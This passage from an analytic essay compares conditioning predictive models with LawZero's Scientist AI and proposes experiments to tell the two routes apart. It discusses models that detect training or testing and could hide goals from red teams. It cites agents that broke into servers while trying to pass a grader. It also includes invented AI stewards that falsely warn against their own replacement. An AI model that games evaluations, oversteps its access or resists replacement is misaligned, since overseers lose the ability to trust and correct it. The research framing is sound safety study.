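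Anthropic's model with zero steps of RLHF may not have been a true base model. Commenters noted that it might already have been fine-tuned to answer as if every question came after 14 conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. If so, the Anthropic and OpenAI results may not conflict.

A rise in the score after post-training could also mean only that training selected an eager, agreeable character, as the persona selection account would predict. A base model's score near 50% could mean either that the model has no leaning or that it has not understood the task.

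### Goals as improbable success

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) gives a more exact test for cases where the tester can name the goal. The test compares the system with hypothetical policies that each achieve the goal to a given degree and are otherwise as random as possible. The more accurately the best-matching policy predicts the system's choices, the more goal-directed the system is with respect to that goal.

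Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between left and right, and the goal is to go right. If it goes right 90% of the time, the closest policy is one that goes right with probability 0.9. The system's score is 0.53 bits per choice, which is how much better this policy predicts its choices than a coin flip would. A system that always goes right scores 1 bit, and one that goes right half the time scores 0. A system that always goes left also scores 1 bit, because the comparison includes policies that work against the goal. Making the score negative for any system that does worse than chance would separate the two cases.

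The measure captures how unlikely it is that a system succeeded by accident. Bengio and colleagues use a similar idea when they say that intention is hard to establish but has a recognisable sign, which is that a system reliably produces an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach.

The measure is harder to apply to a predictor. A program that forecasts rain on most days in a rainy city would score highly for the goal of saying "rain", even though it has no preference for rain. The tester must therefore test for goals about what the forecasts cause, and compare the predictor with an equally accurate one that lacks the goal. The tester also has to guess which goal to test for, which is difficult when the goal is hidden.

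### A walk that follows its forecast

Bengio and colleagues try to avoid this search by removing anything from training that would select for goals. Consequence invariance, the rule that no training signal may depend on the effects of a predictor's outputs, also has a mathematical version. It uses swaps of possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as exchanging heads and tails in every future coin flip. A training process is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. A process that favored one of two equally good Predictors because its forecasts led to heads would fail, since it would have to favor the other after the swap.

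The paper's example is a walker on a line of whole numbers who steps left or right at each tick. The chance of a step to the right equals the probability that the Predictor announces for it, except that it can't go below 1/4 or above 3/4. (The paper's formula has the inequality reversed, which contradicts its statement that forecasts in this range are self-consistent.) Any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 therefore makes itself correct, so calibration gives no reason to prefer one over another.

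A Predictor could steer the walker towards 10 by predicting 0.75 whenever the walker is below 10 and 0.25 whenever it is above. Starting from 0, the walker would then reach 10 within 20 steps about 64% of the time, compared with 3% under a Predictor that always predicts 0.5, even though both Predictors are perfectly calibrated.

Swapping left and right shows the difference. The mirror image of a step right from 5 is a step left from −5, so an invariant Predictor must give both steps the same probability. Its probabilities for a step right from 5 and a step right from −5 must therefore add up to 1.

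| Probability of a step right | Always says 0.5 | Steers to 10 | Steers to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From −5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| From 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| From 5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Sum for −5 and 5 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

The test catches the Predictor that steers to 10 but misses the one that steers to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. In a variant, the walker moves around a circle and receives a random starting point after deployment. No position is then special, so an invariant Predictor can't steer towards any of them. In general, the protection depends on how many such swaps exist and whether people can describe the swapped events in words. Bengio and colleagues do not analyse this.

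The walker also shows how a developer could break the rule by accident. Suppose the developer compares two versions of a Predictor and keeps the one whose forecasts score better in use. A version that always predicts 0.5 averages a log penalty of 0.69 per step, while one that always predicts 0.75, or always 0.25, averages 0.56. The developer would keep the version that pushes the walker harder. The Scientist AI rules forbid choosing between versions by their errors after deployment. Observations of those errors may enter only as ordinary records in the dataset for a later training run.

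### Why behaviour cannot certify the rule

Bengio and colleagues say consequence invariance is difficult to test or certify from a system's behaviour. To show a violation, a tester must find a swap that changes the event in question while preserving the past and the prior. That is easy with left and right on an empty line. But "the laboratory keeps its funding" and "the laboratory loses its funding" have different causes and different probabilities, so a tester cannot simply swap them.

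A Predictor may also fail the test because of harmless lopsided errors, as a randomly initialised network almost certainly will, while a useless Predictor that gives every question the same probability passes. Bengio and colleagues therefore impose the requirement on training rather than on the finished Predictor. An auditor would read the training code to check what affects the penalty, the weight updates and the choice between versions.

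They suggest writing such code so that one part of the objective learns explanations from the fixed dataset and a second part trains forecasts of the future based on those explanations. A "stop-gradient" between the two parts would prevent errors in the forecasts from changing the explanations. They have not yet analysed whether this satisfies the mathematical version of the rule.

### The safety bound

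Even without a signal that rewards danger, training could produce a dangerous Predictor by chance. The paper's main theorem puts an upper bound on the probability of this. The paper defines a Predictor as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of a designer-specified harm by more than a set threshold, compared with never answering. The Bayesian posterior, not the Predictor, gives the probability of the harm.

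Bengio and colleagues then sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss, so that those in the same band are about equally far from the posterior overall. The bound uses two numbers:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, when the networks are randomly initialised.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training can raise the dangerous fraction within a band.

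At every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The probability on the left is an average of the dangerous fractions in the bands, weighted by how likely training is to be in each band. The fraction in any band is at most C_bad times its starting value, by the definition of C_bad, and that starting value is at most R_shell, by the definition of R_shell. Every fraction is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, and so is their average. For example, if one network in a million is dangerous in the worst band and training multiplies the fraction by at most 100, the probability is at most 1 in 10,000.

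The bound is therefore useful if the product of R_shell and C_bad is small, but the theorem requires only that C_bad be finite. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were ten billion, the bound would be 10, which is no constraint, since a probability can't exceed 1. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the chance of a dangerous outcome is extremely small under clearly stated conditions, and describes its argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions.

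The argument for a small C_bad is that no training signal points towards danger, so training could concentrate dangerous Predictors only through an accidental link between danger and something it does respond to, such as the shape of the loss around a network. But training routinely finds networks that random initialisation would practically never produce. Comparing networks within a band controls for loss, but it doesn't show how trained networks differ from random ones with the same loss.

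For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require the guardrail to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of them, or 10,000 turns in all. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 10^-20000. They call the numbers illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence.

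If the errors are not independent, though, the fraction could be far larger. Networks generalise, so they tend to make similar errors on similar questions. Suppose one network in a million has learned to read emotional dependence as a sign of recovery. That misconception could produce all 10,000 errors, so the dangerous fraction would be at least one in a million, however many turns the harm required.

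An appendix to the paper gives a geometric argument that dangerous Predictors are rare. It represents a Predictor's deviations from the posterior as a vector with one coordinate for each possible query. The vectors in a band have about the same length, but a dangerous one has an unusually large share of its squared length in the few coordinates that matter for the harm. If 10 of 10,000 coordinates matter and all directions are equally likely, those 10 contain 0.1% of the squared length on average, and the probability that they contain at least 1% is below 10^-16.

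The rarity comes mainly from the number of separate errors the harm requires and their size relative to typical ones, and less from the number of possible queries. With 100,000 queries, if the harm still needs ten times the average share in 10 coordinates, the probability is again below 10^-16. With only one harmful coordinate, it is about 1 in 600. Bengio and colleagues therefore have good reason to restrict the theorem to harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones. They also warn that the argument weakens if the harmful errors lie in directions where the loss is nearly flat, because many networks can then share them.

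The safety argument also requires a limit on total risk, because many answers that are each acceptable could add up to a serious risk. Suppose the guardrail blocks any answer that raises the log-odds of a harm by 0.02 or more, and each released answer raises them by 0.01. If the effects add up, 500 answers raise the log-odds by 5, which multiplies the odds by about 150. Even a Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would not prevent this.

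### Trying to refute the bound

Bengio and colleagues propose a way to test the claim that R_shell is small.

1. Researchers initialise many networks at random and record their losses.
2. They train many networks independently and record the losses these reach.
3. They search for dangerous Predictors in narrow loss bands, especially the ones where training tends to end up.

Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would count against the claim. If they were trained networks, the result would show that the product of C_bad and R_shell is not small, but not which factor was responsible. An adversarial search can prove that a dangerous Predictor exists, but estimating what fraction of Predictors are dangerous requires a random sample.

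Finding none would prove much less. If a fraction f of Predictors is dangerous, the chance of seeing none in N independent samples is (1 − f)^N. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence limit on f of about 3/N. A thousand clean models would show only that the fraction is probably below 0.3%. A limit of one in a million would require three million clean models, and no feasible sample could give a limit near 10^-20000. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so training a thousand would take about 20 million.

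These limits also assume that the tests catch every dangerous Predictor. If they catch only half, a thousand models that pass give a limit of 0.6%. The definition of danger also refers to a posterior that nobody can compute, so researchers would have to use some observable substitute.

R_shell is also hard to sample. It covers all loss bands that random networks could reach, including the low ones where a useful Predictor would be, but a randomly initialised network almost always has a high loss. Drawing more random networks therefore provides almost no information about the low bands. Bengio and colleagues suggest using methods from statistical physics that estimate how many states a system has at each energy level. They also mention stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to training so that a network keeps moving among different sets of weights. These methods could provide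 samples at lower losses. However, Bengio and colleagues say that such probes can refute a claim of rarity but cannot certify it on their own.

They also propose a check on C_bad. Researchers would take Predictors with similar losses, choose a proxy for danger, and test whether they can predict which Predictors are dangerous from properties that training responds to, such as the gradients and curvature of the loss. Suppose 1% of the Predictors in a band underestimate a chosen set of risks, but 20% of those with unusually large gradients do. Training that favoured large gradients could then raise the dangerous fraction by up to a factor of 20. This experiment looks feasible with small networks, though it could miss a property that nobody thought to measure.

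### Models that notice disturbances to their activations

All of these tests assume that a model behaves the same way when tested as it would in use. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) investigates one way this assumption could fail. Dropout sets a random share of a network's activations to zero. Developers use it in training to make networks more robust, and normally turn it off afterwards. Gaussian noise adds small random amounts to the activations, and developers sometimes use it when running a finished model. A model that could tell the two apart would have a clue about whether it was in training, whatever text it was processing.

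The researchers, all at LawZero, tested eight open-weight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They showed each model two sentences, disturbed its activations on one of them, and asked which sentence was affected. Every model reached at least about 80% accuracy once the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100%. The models could still answer simple questions about what the sentences said, so they were not just picking the disturbed sentence regardless of the question.

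In tests with a single sentence, the researchers asked the models whether there had been a disturbance. When there had been none, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest disturbance strengths, most models answered yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and at least 95.9% for noise.

The models found it much harder to name the disturbance. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate as both kinds of disturbance grew stronger. Qwen3-32B had a strong initial preference for the answer "dropout" and recognised noise at most 14.5% of the time. When the options were "masking" and "jitter", it had almost no initial preference, and its accuracy on noise reached 86.7%. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern. Most of the other models learned to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance from labelled examples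 in the prompt, and the two Qwen models learned less well when the researchers swapped the labels.

The developers of one of the models, Olmo3.1-32B, publish versions from each stage of its training, so the base model could be compared with its post-trained versions. The base model already identified the disturbed sentence more often than chance, and every later version was more than 95% accurate. But when asked whether there had been any disturbance, the base model answered at chance. Later stages of post-training made the model answer "no" more often, both to this question and to any other without a clear answer, such as whether a coin had landed on heads. A post-trained model's denials about itself can therefore come from a general habit of saying no when unsure, and anyone comparing markers of agentic behaviour needs to check for this. All the prompts used a chat format, which may have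 put the base model at a disadvantage.

According to their technical manuals, none of the eight models was trained with dropout or noise, so they had no opportunity to learn that dropout is a sign of training. A model trained with dropout might learn this, and Fornasiere and colleagues point out that it would have an incentive to use it. If the expected answer differs from the one the model would otherwise give, a wrong answer changes its weights during training but not in use. The study doesn't show any model acting on this difference.

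Some clues that a model is being trained or tested are more obvious than dropout, which many recent developers no longer use. Fornasiere and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its recent models can distinguish the training distribution from deployment. They also cite the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers during a security test while reasoning about how to pass the evaluation's grader.

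Scientist AI would remove the reward for influencing events, but a Predictor could still detect whether it was in training or under test. If it had acquired a hidden goal, it could answer accurately whenever it detected a test, and the red team would judge it safe. Differences in dropout could reveal a test, but a developer can prevent this by using the same settings in training, testing and deployment. Clues in the queries are harder to remove, because a red team has to ask about dangerous situations far more often than ordinary users do.

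## Experiments that would tell the two routes apart

Most published experiments bear on one route at a time, and their results often fit both. A result favours one view over another only if the two views gave it different probabilities beforehand. Supporters of both routes expect a base model to represent much of what is true, because the truth helps to predict text, so the probes that recovered correct answers from models trained to answer wrongly don't favour either route. Both sides also expect a base model to write like a schemer when its prompt suggests one, and a perfect Scientist AI Predictor would produce much the same text if someone asked what a schemer would write next.

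The proposals seldom contradict each other outright and differ mainly over what is good enough. Hubinger and colleagues concede that nobody can condition a text predictor directly on a claim being true, and Bengio and colleagues agree that existing language models understand language well.

| Situation | Conditioning | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| Most authors are wrong | A prompt that implies a better author gets a better answer | A query in factual syntax gets the right answer if other evidence contradicts the authors |
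| The training text contains scheming | Tolerable if the prompt points to some other author | The text becomes evidence about schemers, and the Predictor doesn't take up their aims |
| Choosing a starting point | An existing base model will do | Training has to start from random weights |
| Nobody has worked out the answer | Ability stops near what some person or group could plausibly produce | The data, the prior and computing power set the limit |

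Nobody appears to have trained the kind of model described in the right-hand column, so a comparison has to start by building at least a small one.

### When most sources are wrong

The most direct comparison is to train small models from scratch on records of an invented world. A program sets the facts, such as which towns have poisoned wells, and then writes the records. These include instrument readings, reports from a gazette that is right 95% of the time, and reports from rumour sheets that call 90% of clean wells and 60% of poisoned wells clean.

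The program sets these rates, so it can also calculate what a careful reader should believe. Suppose half of all wells are poisoned, and for one town eight rumour sheets report a clean well while two gazette reports say it is poisoned. If the reports are independent, the rumour sheets multiply the odds that the well is clean by 1.5⁸, or about 26, and the gazette reports multiply the odds that it is poisoned by 19², or 361. The probability of poison is then about 0.93, even though eight of the ten reports say the well is clean.

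Three groups of models with the same architecture and computing budget learn from this world. The first reads the records as plain text without sources. The second reads them with a source and date attached to each. The third reads the labelled records and trains on the Scientist AI objective, so it must also estimate the unobserved truth of each claim. The researchers query the first two groups by comparing the probabilities of "poisoned" and "clean" after a place name, optionally with a source label in front. They query the third group in factual syntax.

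The table gives the answers to expect if each method works as its supporters hope. The invented world also has underground lakes, which feed some of the wells but which no instrument can reach.

| What the researchers ask about | Plain text | Labelled text with a well-chosen prompt | Labelled text with truth variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells that most sources describe correctly | Right | Right | Right |
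| Wells where rumour sheets outnumber a correct gazette | Mostly wrong | Right, if the prompt carries the gazette's label | Right |
| Wells that every source gets wrong but an instrument has measured | Mostly wrong | Right, if the prompt asks for a reading | Right |
| Lakes that every source calls clean, though readings from the wells they feed show poison | Wrong | Wrong, unless the model can write a believable reading from a lake | Right |
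| Lakes that every source wrongly calls clean, with no wells nearby | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The fourth row matters most. No record describes these lakes correctly, so there is no good author to imitate. The user's best chance of a correct answer is to ask the labelled model for an instrument reading from a lake, a kind of document that doesn't exist in its training text. A Predictor should infer the answer from the wells if it has learned what "poisoned" means there and can apply the word to a lake. If it predicted clean lakes as often as the sources report them, that would count against Bengio and colleagues, who assume that explanations in the posterior will rely mostly on facts about the world.

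The first and last rows can't separate the methods. Any competent model gets the first row right, and in the last row the evidence itself is misleading, so even the exact posterior gives the wrong answer. They are still useful checks. A model that fails on the first row is too weak for its other answers to be informative, and a model that succeeds on the last has probably picked up a clue that the program's designers left in by mistake.

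Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, ran the closest published experiment to the plain-text part of this design. Each maths problem in his main corpus appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59% of the total probability it assigned to that solution and all possible wrong ones. When a single false rule produced all the errors, models of every size split the probability about evenly. In a related test, the models preferred the solution that followed a false rule in 72% of pairs when such solutions made up 60% of the text, and in 90% when they made up 80%. The plain-text models would therefore probably fail wherever most sources share the same mistake. Krestnikov's models had neither source labels nor truth variables.

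Krestnikov's work also shows two ways to get the measurement wrong. Suppose a model only copies the frequencies in its training text, where half the solutions are correct and the rest are split evenly among ten errors. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05, so the correct solution wins every pairwise comparison even though the model has no bias toward truth. Krestnikov avoids this by adding up the probabilities of all the possible errors. Very small models also assign probability to answers that never appeared in training. On one set of problems, after training with no false rule, his 3.5-million-parameter model gave correct solutions only 64.1% of the probability, compared with 99.7% for the 86-million-parameter model. Each model size therefore needs a control trained on text without errors.

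Existing tools could help to build the corpus. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) describes a generator that uses GPT-5 to invent websites with set levels of credibility. How often a site publishes is unrelated to its credibility, so a model can't judge trustworthiness by volume. *The SMeL Test* (2025) uses documents that GPT-4o wrote in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to a fan fiction site. Both test whether already trained models can judge the documents they are given. For training a model from scratch, simple templates may be safer than text written by a large model, which could introduce real-world knowledge.

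### How many models the comparison needs

Chance would affect a test of whether truth variables outperform source labels on the lakes fed by poisoned water. Models that start from different random weights give different answers after the same training, and a different set of lakes would give a different score.

Krestnikov's results suggest how large the first effect is. He trained each model with four random seeds and tested it on 500 problems. The standard deviation of the scores across seeds was between 1.0 and 3.6 percentage points, depending on the model and corpus. He calculated it by dividing by the number of runs. The usual estimate divides by one fewer, which would raise the largest figure to about 4.2.

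For the second effect, suppose there are 500 lakes with two questions about each. If answers about the same lake have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 questions are equivalent to about 667 independent ones. When half the answers are right, this adds a standard deviation of 1.9 points. (Ten questions about each of 100 lakes would be equivalent to only 182 independent ones and would add 3.7 points.) Together, the two effects give a standard deviation of √(4.2² + 1.9²), or about 4.6 points.

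With k models in each group, the smallest difference that a standard test would detect 80% of the time is roughly

(t₀.₉₇₅ + t₀.₈₀) × 4.6 × √(2/k)

where the t values come from Student's t distribution with 2k − 2 degrees of freedom. With eight models in each group this is (2.14 + 0.87) × 4.6 × 0.5, or about 7 points.

| Models in each group | Smallest difference the test would usually detect |
|---|---|
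| 4 | 11 points |
| 8 | 7 points |
| 16 | 5 points |
| 40 | 3 points |

A difference of 10 points is plausible but only a guess, since nobody has measured this effect. Krestnikov's models solved 10 to 17 points more problems when their training text contained random errors than when it contained one consistent false rule, so changing the structure of the text alone can make a difference that large. Eight models in each group would be enough to detect a 10-point difference, but four might well be too few. Comparing three groups in pairs would call for a stricter test, which would raise the threshold for eight models to about 8 points.

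Adding more lakes would not make up for having few models, because the variation between training runs would remain. Even with unlimited questions, four models in each group would detect a difference 80% of the time only if it were at least about 10 points. The full comparison needs 24 models, plus the controls. That is feasible at 86 million parameters, since Krestnikov did his work on his own computer and rented or borrowed GPUs. At the scale that Tice and colleagues used, 24 models would take about 480,000 GPU-hours. If eight models in each group showed no difference, the truth variables would probably have no large advantage, but they could still give a gain of 3 points.

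### Adding a schemer to the training text

Experimenters can use the same world to test whether a model adopts the aims of the people and machines it reads about. Suppose an AI steward runs the waterworks in each town. The program adds letters in which stewards warn that people will fall ill if anyone replaces them. The warnings are false, and records from towns that replaced their steward show no rise in illness. The letters might make up 1% of the text, the share of synthetic documents about AI that Tice and colleagues used.

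Each of the three kinds of training has three versions: one with the stewards' letters, one with no warnings, and one that attributes the same false warnings to human officials who have nothing to gain. The last version is needed because a model could believe a false warning without adopting anyone's goal. If the model overestimates the danger equally whoever gives the warning, the experiment has measured the effect of misinformation rather than the adoption of a goal.

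A fair measurement is harder because text models produce text, while the Predictor returns probabilities. All of them can forecast, so the researchers could ask each model how likely illness is after a town replaces its steward, and record how far the answer exceeds the true rate. They should also ask each model to predict how a steward's letter continues. Every model should predict another plea, since predicting stewards well includes predicting what they write.

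According to LawZero, its system explains human text instead of imitating it, so the truth-variable models should predict the pleas accurately and still give the true rate of illness. Supporters of conditioning would expect the plain-text models to overestimate the danger when the prompt doesn't indicate an author, and the labelled models to do much better when the prompt has a water inspector's label. If the plain-text models don't overestimate the danger, the experiment can't show whether either method prevents that error, and the researchers would need more letters or fewer records from towns that replaced their stewards.

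The models that Tice and colleagues trained on documents about good and bad AIs are the closest published comparison, although that work had no labelled or truth-variable version. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) trains models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one that always replies in German, and tests whether the models can recognise a chatbot from examples of its behaviour. Similarly, the corpus could describe the stewards' habits without quoting them. If the descriptions alone changed a model's forecasts, labelling the stewards' own words would not be enough.

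Overestimating the danger doesn't show that a model has a goal. *agents vs predictors concrete differentiating factors*, a follow-up to the conditioning proposal, suggests ways to tell a deceptive agent from a model that is only predicting one. A predictor should change its answers when it learns what most such agents do, whereas an agent has little reason to change its aims. Suppose 99% of deceptive AIs would see through a certain trap and 1% would fall for it. A single deceptive agent will most likely see through it every time, but a predictor averages over all of them, so about 1% of its answers should reveal the deception. Three hundred samples from a predictor would have a 95% chance of including at least one such answer.

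The simplest of these tests fills the prompt with examples of the model behaving badly. An agent that wants to behave well should ignore the examples, while a predictor should infer that it is writing a bad character and continue the bad behavior. According to the post, such tests are mainly useful for comparing models, because even a helpful agent can learn something from what other helpful agents do. The tests also require the model to believe what the testers tell it. Both routes are meant to produce a predictor, so showing that a model is one doesn't favor either route.

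### Starting from a pretrained model

Whether a Predictor can start from an existing language model greatly affects its training cost. The invented world allows a clean test with four groups of models, one for each combination of starting point and objective. Two groups start from random weights, and two start from models that have already learned to predict the plain text. In each pair, one group then trains on next-token prediction and the other on the Scientist AI objective, with the same labelled records. The measures are again the accuracy on lakes and the error about replacing stewards.

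Comparing the pretrained models trained on each objective shows what the new objective adds to an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues would expect it to improve accuracy and safety. Comparing the models with the new objective across the two starting points shows what effects of the earlier training remain. Bengio and colleagues would expect the pretrained models to do worse, because these learned to imitate stewards before they saw any labels. Supporters of conditioning have less reason to expect a large difference, and might expect a pretrained model with labels and a good prompt to do about as well as the others.

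Warnings given after pre-training hardly weakened Llama's belief in plausible falsehoods, which suggests that old beliefs will survive the change of objective. But Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of good examples by adding them only at the end of base-model training. A fine-tuned model may therefore lose the stewards' behaviour while keeping their false beliefs. The researchers should also begin some queries with phrases from the stewards' letters, because behaviour that training seems to have removed can return with the right cue.

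The comparison fails if the models that start from random weights are worse at everything. A model that knows little about stewards can't take up their aims, so the absence of those aims would not be evidence about the method. Researchers could compare only models that score equally well on the ordinary wells, and give the random-weight group enough extra training to catch up.

The answer would also affect how LawZero can work. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio said at the launch that open-source models would help to train the system. That could mean using them to label data or using their weights as a starting point. The 2026 safety paper rules out starting from their weights for the Predictor itself.

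### Questions that experts get wrong

Conditioning is limited to roughly what some person or group could plausibly write, while Scientist AI has no such limit in principle, so questions at that limit should separate the two routes. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to weigh scientific theories against directly observed evidence without deferring to current consensus.

A test on real language needs expert errors that were discovered only after the training text ends, and that text must contain evidence for the right answer. Talkie, the model trained on English text from before 1931, shows why the evidence matters. Most geologists of the time rejected the idea that continents move, although they knew about matching fossils and rocks on opposite sides of the Atlantic, so a careful reader might have disagreed with them. Textbooks also gave the number of human chromosomes as 48, until better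 methods showed in 1956 that there are 46. The older text contained little evidence against 48, so a perfect posterior would probably repeat the mistake.

The questions must also include cases where the experts were right to dismiss an idea, such as N-rays, a supposed new radiation that physicists rejected around 1904. Without such cases, a model that always disagreed with the consensus would get a perfect score.

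The comparison has four groups:

- the base model with the best prompts that a search can find
- the same architecture trained on labelled text, also with the best prompts
- a model trained on truth variables
- human specialists who haven't seen the answer

The researchers should search for prompts using one set of questions and run the final test on another. They would then compare the probability each model assigns to the correct claim.

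A person can write something more accurate than the expert consensus. Alfred Wegener had argued for moving continents since 1912, so a text predictor could produce the right answer by continuing a document in his style. But the person writing the prompt would have to know that Wegener was right. Prompts that ask for the best geologist of the period, or for a textbook from a later decade, would test whether the model can choose the right view itself. Supporters of conditioning would expect the text predictor to do about as well as a very good specialist on such prompts, and Scientist AI's supporters would expect the truth-trained model to do better on questions where the evidence was already in the text.

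If all the models scored close to the specialists, the questions might be too hard. That is a real risk, because both frontier models and specialists mostly failed on the 405 questions that Sehwag and colleagues wrote about experimental results. Collecting enough questions would also be difficult. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% accuracy takes nearly 400 questions if the two models' errors are unrelated, and historians of science would need a long time to compile that many clear cases in which experts overlooked available evidence.

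*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a smaller test that researchers can run now. The prompt gives a model examples of true claims that sound true and false claims that sound false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". The test then uses common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. A model that has learned to recognise what sounds true will do badly. During pre-training, models moved back and forth between following the truth and following what sounded true, so more training did not steadily improve them. The final version of a model could therefore do worse than earlier ones, so researchers should compare several checkpoints from each run.

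### Labels and prompting together

A developer could combine parts of the two routes by training an ordinary text predictor on records with source labels, as in Scientist AI, and then prompting it with the label of a good source. The labelled models in the invented world already do this, and they are a much stronger rival to the truth variables than the plain-text models.

With good prompts, the combined route should match the truth-variable models on any well that a gazette or an instrument describes correctly. The researchers have to choose the label, which they can do by checking which sources agree with the instruments. The combined route should also resist the stewards' warnings as long as the prompt names an inspector, though earlier inoculation experiments suggest that a stray cue could let the stewards' influence back in. It probably falls behind on the lakes and the expert errors,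 because it has no reliable author to imitate there.

Sutradhar and Roger provide some evidence that such labels work beyond the text they appeared with in training. They trained models on machine-written examples to accept tagged statements, then put 50 false facts from two public collections inside the tag. One collection has human-written claims that Wikipedia contradicts, and the other has altered facts about well-known subjects. Versions from three model families, all trained with reinforcement learning, treated between 74% and 100% of these false claims as true without mentioning the prompt as their source.

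If the combined route matched the truth variables everywhere except on the lakes, the extra objective would be worth adding only for people who need answers that no source has. Many questions in research and safety may still need such answers.

### Whether small models can stand in for large ones

Only some of Krestnikov's findings hold across model sizes. The even split between the truth and a single consistent false rule appeared in models from 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The preference for truth over random errors appeared only at 86 million parameters on one corpus, but from 12 million on another. At about 415 million parameters, a model with a modern design gave correct solutions about 57% of the probability, while one with an older design gave them only 51%, so architecture may matter as well as size.

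Small models may also have less settled beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a single underlying belief from a model's answers to probability questions, then used it to predict the model's decisions in three subject areas. The inferred beliefs explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the outputs of highly capable models, but much less for weaker models, whose choices followed their beliefs only loosely. A truth variable could therefore fail in a small model because it lacks a stable belief, but work in a larger one.

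Success in a small model could mislead in a different way. In the invented world, "poisoned" always means the same thing and the records follow a few templates, so a network has little chance to confuse what is true with what informed people believe. A good result would show that the objective can overcome a majority of wrong sources, but not that factual syntax keeps its meaning in ordinary language. The stewards' letters have a similar limitation, because a model with 86 million parameters is unlikely to understand its own situation well enough to form a plan.

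These limits matter for LawZero's strategy. TRT World quotes Bengio as saying that the aim was to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI laboratories to fund training at the scale of the leading models, because a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it watches. Researchers should therefore repeat the comparison at several model sizes to see whether the truth variables' lead grows or shrinks. If labelled text predictors caught up between 86 million and 3 billion parameters, the new objective would be losing its advantage as models approached the scale LawZero wants.

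## What to work on first

Repeating a comparison at several model sizes takes money and researchers' time, as does studying any other open question about the two routes. Researchers can already test many of the conditioning claims on models that anyone can download, but testing most claims about Scientist AI requires a Predictor that nobody appears to have built. This is a good reason to run the conditioning experiments first, but a weak reason to give the conditioning route most of the money, because how easy a question is to test has little to do with how important the answer is.

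### The case for starting with existing models

Tests on existing models are easy to run. Zhang and colleagues found that forcing just the first word of a base model's answer recovered about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning. An equally simple experiment would put the same questions to a base model and its post-trained version and compare their calibration. The result would matter to both routes. If post-training makes a model's probabilities less reliable, users of the conditioning route should stay with base models, and LawZero should be wary of using post-trained models to label its data. In another test, Llama came to treat false claims as true despite a warning on every document, which is a problem for anyone who relies on source labels.

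Hubinger and colleagues also expect that when a predictor can write a full solution to AI safety, other developers will soon have equally capable models and may use them carelessly. Researchers therefore need to learn how to use predictors before then, and weaker models would already be useful. For example, a model that imitates one researcher, conditioned on that person having slept well and being in a good mood, could work as the researcher does on their best days, for many days in a row.

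They also think predictors are easier to understand than most other AI systems. They compare the choice to designing a record-breaking bridge using a simulation that favours steel but models it poorly. An engineer who worries about what the simulation leaves out may sensibly choose concrete.

### Where easy tests can mislead

The properties that researchers can test today may not be the ones that matter in a more capable model. Finding no sign of hidden goals in a small model is almost no evidence about whether a model has them if it can tell when people are testing it.

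Conditioning is also limited to roughly what people could produce. A laboratory that wanted more would need another method, and experiments on prompting would not provide one.

The third difficulty is that the leading systems now depend heavily on reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues expected other developers to copy whatever kind of model first proved transformative, since training a different kind is expensive and uncertain. They saw this as a reason to think predictors would spread, but agents are now in the lead, so the same reasoning suggests that developers will copy agents instead.

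These objections apply more strongly to relying on conditioning than to experimenting with it. Finding a well-calibrated base model would be useful even if nobody deployed it, because LawZero's labelling program and many safety tools could use one.

### What a predictor would demand of a laboratory

Hubinger and colleagues call deployment one of the largest difficulties with their approach. Training a powerful predictor is expensive, but trying a new prompt costs almost nothing, so one careless user can undo a laboratory's careful work. They imagine an employee who asks the model about his future great-grandchildren, or about share prices in the year he plans to retire. If the model predicts that manipulative AIs will be writing by then, its answer could be manipulative too.

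The danger grows with the difficulty of the request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns a 2% probability to a manipulative AI having written the document it is continuing. A user asks for a good research note, which human authors would produce 10% of the time and the AI 20%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the AI wrote the note is 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.098), or about 4%. If the user instead asks for a complete solution to AI safety, which humans would produce 0.1% of the time and the AI 2%, the probability rises to 0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.00098), or about 29%.

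Asking for too little is also risky, because a less careful developer may cause a disaster in the meantime. Hubinger and colleagues think conditioning on a good outcome can be better than simply hoping for one, mainly when the model assigns a probability well below 50% to a malign superintelligence already existing. One advantage is that the predicted researchers only have to find the answer, so a user could condition on a nuclear war that spares some safety researchers, then use their results in the real world, where no war happened.

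A laboratory would need several kinds of discipline:

- Filters would block unsafe prompts, and managers would plan testing and deployment in detail.
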